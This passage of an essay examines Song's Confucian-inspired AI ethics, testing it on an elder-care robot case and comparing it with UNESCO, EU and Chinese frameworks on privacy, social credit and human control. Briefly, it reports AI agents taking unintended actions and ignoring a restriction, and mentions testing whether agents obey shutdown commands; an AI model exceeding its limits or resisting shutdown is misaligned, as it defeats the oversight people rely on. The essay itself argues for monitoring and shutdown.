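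Wisdom education would also be slow to influence AI development. The people training today's most powerful models left school years ago, and a child who starts wisdom education now won't be running an AI company for decades. Song wants the inquiry to last a lifetime, so it could in principle reach engineers and executives, but she doesn't say how. Wisdom could still be worth teaching, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for regulation.

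### A robot for an elderly parent

Elder care was one of the developments that most alarmed the Confucian scholars in Song's 2020 survey, so it is a fair test of her ideas. For example, an 82-year-old woman might live alone while her son, who works in another city, considers buying her a robot that can lift her, remind her to take her pills and chat with her.

A designer who accepted Song's conditions would think about everyone the robot affects, including the mother, the son and the paid carers who may lose work. The robot would have to adapt as the mother's memory or wishes changed. Because the designer would see her as part of a web of relationships, the robot might suggest ringing a neighbour instead of always talking to her itself. The designer would also rule out baby talk, because the robot should show compassion without condescension.

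According to the Berggruen Institute, Song's colleague Jennifer Bourne argues in a chapter on care robots in the same volume that matching a robot's voice, appearance and manner to the local culture can lead people to see it as a genuine companion. This fits Song's demand for openness to different customs, but it partly conflicts with her idea of companionship. Song wants AI to make people examine their own conduct, and a robot that seems like a devoted friend could make it easier for the son to stop thinking about his mother.

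The son should ask whether he is buying the robot for his mother's comfort or his own convenience. Di Toro explains that Confucian family duties are mutual, and that contemporary thinkers prefer to leave filial piety out of the values for AI because it depends on human family ties and emotions. If they are right, the robot can do the lifting but can't fulfil the son's duty for him. If his mother doesn't want a machine in the house, harmony would require him to take her refusal seriously and be open to changing his plan.

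A regulator would write rules that are easy to revise and study how the machine affects families and care workers, as well as whether it drops people. Compassion would also be a good reason to ban robots that keep lonely people talking to sell them things.

Suppose the mother falls, isn't badly hurt, and asks the robot not to tell her son. Compassion for her is a reason to stay silent, but compassion for both of them may be a reason to tell him, since the next fall could be worse. In the interest of harmony, mother and son should talk it over, but the robot has to decide what to do that night. Someone who starts from individual rights would say that a competent adult decides who learns about her health. Song distrusts the idea of the self-contained individual, so she might favour involving the family, but she gives no rule for deciding.

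Her conditions also don't settle how many of the son's visits the robot may replace, or whether a family with little money should spend it on a robot or a human helper. When the robot wears out, universal camaraderie doesn't determine whether to repair it. In Tokyo she cited a traditional ethic against wantonly destroying things that heaven has created, but that ethic may not cover a robot made in a factory.

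Foundational values are meant to underlie specific rules, so they will inevitably leave some gaps. But a home robot might face something like the fall within a month, and its designer would have to take a default, such as the mother's consent, from outside Song's framework.

### How two of her claims look in 2026

Song argues for wisdom education partly by contrasting human and machine intelligence. In the UNESCO essay she describes machine intelligence as confined to "specific domain knowledge and goal-oriented linear thinking", whereas humans can change course, reverse their assumptions and live with paradox. On her Tokyo slides she called machine intelligence "straight-line intelligence" and human intelligence "yinyang intelligence", a term she took from Robin Wang. In Di Toro's account, Wang was less categorical and left open the possibility that AI could learn yinyang intelligence from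 Daoism.

Recent work in mathematics is strong evidence against Song's version. AI systems have proved results that human mathematicians had tried to prove for years without success. Finding such a proof often requires abandoning a promising approach or questioning a shared assumption, abilities that Song attributes only to humans. General-purpose models also write software and hold conversations, so they are not confined to one domain.

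Part of the contrast still holds. A mathematical problem has a definite goal, and a computer can check the proof, so these discoveries don't show that machines have inner experience or know what is worth wanting. Song would do better to base her distinction on experience, which she also mentions, and drop the claims about ability, which her case for wisdom education doesn't need. If machines outdo people at solving problems, a school system that values people mainly as problem-solvers is even less adequate, and her questions about what else a human life is for become more urgent.

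She also claims that "Fear of AI systems is, in fact, a fear of fellow human beings." This is true of many fears, including those about surveillance, fraud and autonomous weapons. But AI developers have reported that their agents sometimes took actions nobody intended, so a person can fear such an agent while thinking its makers are at worst overconfident.

Song could reply that humans chose to build the agents and that the agents learned from human data, which is why she urges people to leave behind data that reflect moral deliberation. This reply rightly keeps responsibility with people, but the idea that technology merely reflects human intentions still fails, because the agents did what their makers did not intend. An engineer also can't learn why an agent ignored a restriction through self-reflection alone. The engineer needs tests, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the agent down.

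Harmony and compassion pass both tests, since neither depends on what machines can do. Universal camaraderie also passes, as long as nobody takes "companion" to mean "safe". On safety, Song's earlier advice in *Noema*, to guide AI and sometimes suppress it, fits the agents of 2026 much better than her later suggestion that people are really only afraid of one another.

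## How does her view differ from universalist approaches to AI ethics?

Universalist documents on AI start from rights that each person holds, so they supply many of the defaults that Song's framework lacks. The broadest is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which 193 member states adopted by acclamation in November 2021, according to UNESCO. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) reports that independent experts wrote the guidelines, though the European Commission had set up their group. Chinese official texts are harder to classify because they appeal both to shared human values and to each country's right to its own approach.

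| | Who sets the values | What justifies them | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Thinkers from many traditions, in dialogue | The oneness of all beings | Nobody, though she addresses them to all humanity |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Member states, after work by 24 experts from all continents | Human dignity and human rights law | Nobody by law; states apply them voluntarily |
| EU guidelines | Experts working for the Commission | Rights that people have because they are human | Nobody by law; they guide AI developers and users in the EU |
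| Chinese official texts | Ministries and state-appointed committees | Human welfare, common values and national conditions | Mostly guidance, some for Chinese developers and some for all countries |

None of the four has the force of law, so they differ mainly over what laws should be based on. Some places have since passed laws, including the EU, whose 2024 AI Act bans most uses of AI to read emotions in schools and workplaces. One concern in the Act's preamble, as Di Toro notes, is that emotions may vary a good deal between cultures. European legislators therefore used cultural difference to help justify a single rule for 27 countries.

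### How far apart are they?

UNESCO's text is the closest to Song's position. Its preamble expresses concern about "neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism, value systems" and about poorer countries having too small a part in the debate. The text also describes all living creatures as interconnected and each person as part of a greater whole, which is close to the idea of oneness.

UNESCO treats interconnectedness as one of several values, all of which states have to apply in line with human rights law. Song instead treats oneness as the foundation for everything else and gives rights no such priority. A committee following Song and one following UNESCO might well draw up similar lists of values. But they would differ when a local custom conflicted with somebody's rights, because only the UNESCO committee would know in advance that the custom should give way.

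The EU guidelines seem to conflict more clearly with Song's view because they refer to human "primacy". cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief from a German think tank, explains that the EU guidelines derive rights from people's moral status as human beings. Di Toro thinks the stress on primacy contradicts the guidelines' own call to respect all living beings. But the full sentence concerns primacy in the civil, political, economic and social fields, so it may be more about governments and markets than about animals. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, trace the European concern for the individual to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism. If "primacy" is meant to express that concern, someone can want people to come before the state and still agree with Song that humans don't stand above nature.

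The Chinese texts call for "people-centered" AI without mentioning human primacy. In its 2021 norms, a government committee asked developers to respect human rights and also to "comply with national or regional ethics", two requests that could easily conflict. In a 2022 paper, the foreign ministry asked governments to build ethical systems suited to their national conditions. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told a meeting in Xi'an that AI should draw on more than one region's civilization or one country's culture (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

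Song could have said the same, but Sun also demanded respect for the sovereignty of all countries. In her 2021 introduction, Song asked instead for a discussion "above and beyond individuals, civil organizations, and even nation-states". Sun's version of pluralism protects governments, while Song's represents traditions, which cross borders and often share a country with others. China has Tibetan Buddhists and Uyghur Muslims as well as Confucians, and its foreign ministry can't speak for all of their ethics.

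### Is she a relativist?

Song complains about exported values, but she does not seem to be a relativist, who would hold that right and wrong depend on each culture and that outsiders have no standard by which to judge it. She requires foundational values to "speak to the totality of humanity", and she ended an essay in *Noema* by urging people everywhere to give up zero-sum competition. According to the Berggruen Institute, the forum her centre co-hosted in Hangzhou also began with the question of how to apply "universally accepted governance principles" across cultures.

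She seems to want values that come from many traditions and hold for everyone, though this is an inference from her essays, which don't set out a position on relativism. These aims are compatible, because where an idea comes from doesn't determine where it applies. Indian mathematicians, for example, invented the numerals that most of the world now uses.

Universalists can also accept that shared principles come from several traditions. The Chinese philosopher and diplomat P. C. Chang was vice-chair of the commission that drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The word "conscience" in its first article goes back to his proposal to include *ren*, the Confucian idea of benevolence. So a pluralist who equates human rights with Western values wrongly credits the West alone with a declaration that Chang helped to write.

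Others have looked for a shared ethic without starting from rights. In 1993 the Swiss theologian Hans Küng drafted a declaration on a "global ethic" for the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago. He looked for what the religions already had in common, such as the golden rule, which Confucius taught as "do not do to others what you would not want yourself". This approach produces a short list of principles that few people dispute, but the golden rule offers little guidance on facial recognition, because people differ over how much surveillance they would accept themselves.

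Song's idea of harmony is more ambitious than Küng's approach, since it expects each side to learn from the other and change. It could lead to richer agreements, but it could also produce none.

### Privacy from whom?

Pluralists often point out that the same word, such as "privacy", can cover different values. Fung and Etienne compared the eight principles that a Chinese government committee issued in 2019 with the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. Both included privacy, but in Europe it meant protection from companies and the state, while the Chinese principle protected people only from companies and malicious actors, and the state kept full access to personal data.

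They found a similar difference under "fairness". The European text was about discrimination against individuals, for instance by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text was about reducing regional disparities, upgrading industries and preventing data monopolies. The Europeans also wrote about what AI "must" do, while the Chinese committee asked developers to remove prejudice "as much as possible".

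The law has changed since then. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers state agencies as well as companies. An agency may handle only the data its legal duties require, and must normally notify the people concerned unless doing so would interfere with its work. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, expected little from the draft law in its 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, because officials can always invoke national security or the public interest.

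The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't cover all state surveillance either. It leaves police work to a separate directive and excludes national security. European governments do watch their citizens, but in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's phone and internet records for possible use by investigators. China has no court that would overturn a central government measure in this way. The two systems now differ less in whether the law mentions the state than in who can enforce it against the state.

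This gives universalists their best argument. A government can do more harm to its people than almost anyone else, and it has great influence over what counts as the national tradition. MERICS reported that at least one million Muslims were in detention camps in Xinjiang, that AI played a big role in the repression there, and that several Chinese companies had been linked to software for tracking minorities. An ethic that the Chinese government interprets does nothing for a Uyghur woman whom this software identifies. She needs a standard that the government can't redefine, ideally applied by a judge it can't dismiss.

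Public acceptance in China is a poor defense of state surveillance, because a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority under surveillance. Fung and Etienne come close to this defense when they write that citizens readily accept state access to their data, and compare that access to parents looking at their children's personal information. They also attribute citizens' trust in the state to Confucian tradition, but report that the Japanese, who share much of that tradition, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do.

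Chinese attitudes are more mixed in any case. When the head of Baidu, a technology company, said in 2018 that Chinese people would trade privacy for convenience, he faced intense opposition online. In a 2019 survey cited by MERICS, over 70% of respondents were concerned about privacy violations from facial recognition. A visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring a face scan and won. Most of these complaints were about companies. Complaining about the police is riskier, so people's silence about them is hard to interpret.

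A better pluralist reply is that rights need local support to work. China and the other member states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, which advises against using AI for mass surveillance, but there is little sign that this restrained China's police. An official can dismiss a European guideline as foreign more easily than he can dismiss Mencius, who held that a ruler who abuses his people is no longer a true king and that killing him is not regicide. People may also defend a principle more stubbornly when it is expressed in terms they grew up with. Pak-Hang Wong makes a related point in *Confucian ‘Trustworthy AI’*, arguing that the debate on trustworthy AI has relied on a "thin and acultural" understanding of trust.

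This is a good reason to give rights Confucian or Buddhist foundations as well as Western ones, but not to do without rights, since Mencius's philosophy doesn't entitle the woman in Xinjiang to a lawyer. Song seems to see the problem, since she turned to convivialism for a stronger defence of the individual than she found in East Asian thought. Her position would be stronger if she said openly that some protections hold whatever the outcome of a dialogue between traditions.

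### Her defence of the social credit system

In late 2018, China was building its social credit system, a set of blacklists and local scoring schemes meant to encourage trustworthy behaviour. The US vice-president, Mike Pence, had called the plan "Orwellian". Song's *The West May Be Wrong About China’s Social Credit System* argued that the system was messier and less sinister than Western reports suggested.

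She was right about much of it. There was no single score for every citizen. The government's 2014 plan covered government, commerce, social life and the courts. The best-known penalties, such as bans on flights and expensive hotels, came from Supreme Court rules and were meant for people who defied court decisions. More than 480 local governments were on the national blacklist, and their senior officials faced the same restrictions. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, later called the system "more bogeyman than reality", and argued in *China's social credit score* that people should worry instead about other, more invasive kinds of surveillance, in China and elsewhere.

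Song acknowledged that some schools and universities had turned students away because their parents were on the blacklist, and she called such results alarming. She wanted rules to restrain overzealous officials, as well as a broad consultation, but the participants she named were scholars and policy advisers, not the people with low scores. She mentioned data privacy and abuse only in half a sentence, as "oft-cited concerns".

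She argued on cultural grounds that China has promoted good moral behaviour through government for thousands of years, and that many citizens, tired of fraud and unpaid court debts, see a system that builds trust as necessary. This explains why people might want such a system, but not why they should tolerate its abuses. Her best example shows the argument's limits. Suining County in Jiangsu graded residents from A to D and deducted points for "unauthorized" petitions to higher authorities. The Chinese media and public were furious, and the mayor had to apologise and revise the scheme.

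A pluralist can say that Suining's residents needed no foreign charter to recognise an injustice. A universalist can answer that the residents were defending the freedom to complain about officials without punishment, which human rights charters protect, and that a county mayor is easier to embarrass than a national leader. Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019) agrees with Song that outsiders misunderstand the system, but points out that China lacks the free media and independent courts that might check abuse. Western critics got many of the facts wrong, but it seems they had good reason to ask who could stop the system from being abused.

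### Ethics as political cover

MERICS objects more generally that official Chinese talk of ethics does not restrain surveillance. The facial recognition company Megvii published AI principles and set up an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed foreign members said he had never joined. MERICS also linked Megvii, among other companies, to minority-tracking software. It argues that the leadership sees no contradiction in this because it ranks stability above individual rights. On this reading, "harmony" is part of a political project to keep the regime stable, and "human-machine harmony" may even be a way of preparing people for more monitoring.

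Song has complained of such misuse herself, and a state that detains people for being different is plainly demanding conformity. That is a sound account of what harmony means, but it leaves open how to keep officials from misusing the word. Rights language has the same problem. MERICS notes that "human rights" in Chinese AI principles doesn't imply support for liberal democracy. But outsiders can check a government's claims about rights against treaties and case law, and there is no comparable body of rulings on harmony.

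The report also names Song's centre as a prominent example of how scholarly exchange and the state's soft-power ambitions interact. It cautions against treating all such work as state-driven and says that many scholars sincerely want to ease tensions with the West. Song's published work, including her admission that voicing opposition is a big challenge in China, supports this more generous view.

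Song can't control who quotes her. *Is China's social credit system Orwell's 1984 coming to life?*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, cited her article as an "objective assessment" while rejecting Western criticism, though it included her warning about alarming outcomes. But it would be harder to use her article this way if its criticisms of the system, which never mention Xinjiang, were as detailed as its defence.

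### "China" and "the West"

Comparisons of this sort can also obscure disagreements within China and within the West. In the social credit article, Song criticised Western journalists for overstating how far the Chinese public and government agreed about the pilot schemes. Yet a few lines earlier, she had described "the West's neat dystopian vision" as if the West had only one. Fung and Etienne generalise in the same way when they set "Confucianism" against "Enlightenment".

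Chinese thinkers have long disagreed about machines. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* describes early Confucians and Daoists arguing over whether people should only follow and imitate nature, at a time when stories about mechanical spy birds were causing alarm. Song could fairly reply that comparing traditions requires some generalising, and that her books include the disagreements. Such generalising does the most harm when it shapes policy. If policy is based on the idea that "China" values the group and "the West" values the individual, the Chinese plaintiff who sued the wildlife park can seem un-Chinese.

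### What a common rule would have to settle

Governments are now trying to agree on international norms. In Xi'an, Sun praised two UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has set up. Sun also wants "universally accepted international rules", so China's official position, too, is not consistently relativist.

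Human control is an obvious candidate for such a rule. Sun reported President Xi Jinping's view that AI must always remain under human control, the EU guidelines require human oversight, and China's 2021 norms make humans ultimately responsible. Song, who wrote that people should guide AI and sometimes suppress it, would presumably agree. If delegates to the Global Dialogue tried to write this rule, they would have to decide which humans they meant. It could be the engineer who can switch the system off, the ministry that licenses it, or the person whose loan or liberty depends on its decision. Universalists fear a camera network that tracks a minority because humans may have full control of it.

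Delegates would also need to decide who checks whether states comply. States apply UNESCO's Recommendation voluntarily, and a government that puts sovereignty first will resist foreign inspectors. Song's dialogues might help delegates understand one another's reasons, but she doesn't propose an inspector either.

Agreement is easier on some issues than on others. Engineers from Beijing and Brussels could agree on how to test whether an AI agent obeys a command to shut down without agreeing about the self, the *dao* or the proper role of the state. They would need some agreement on those questions to settle the use of facial recognition in a public square.
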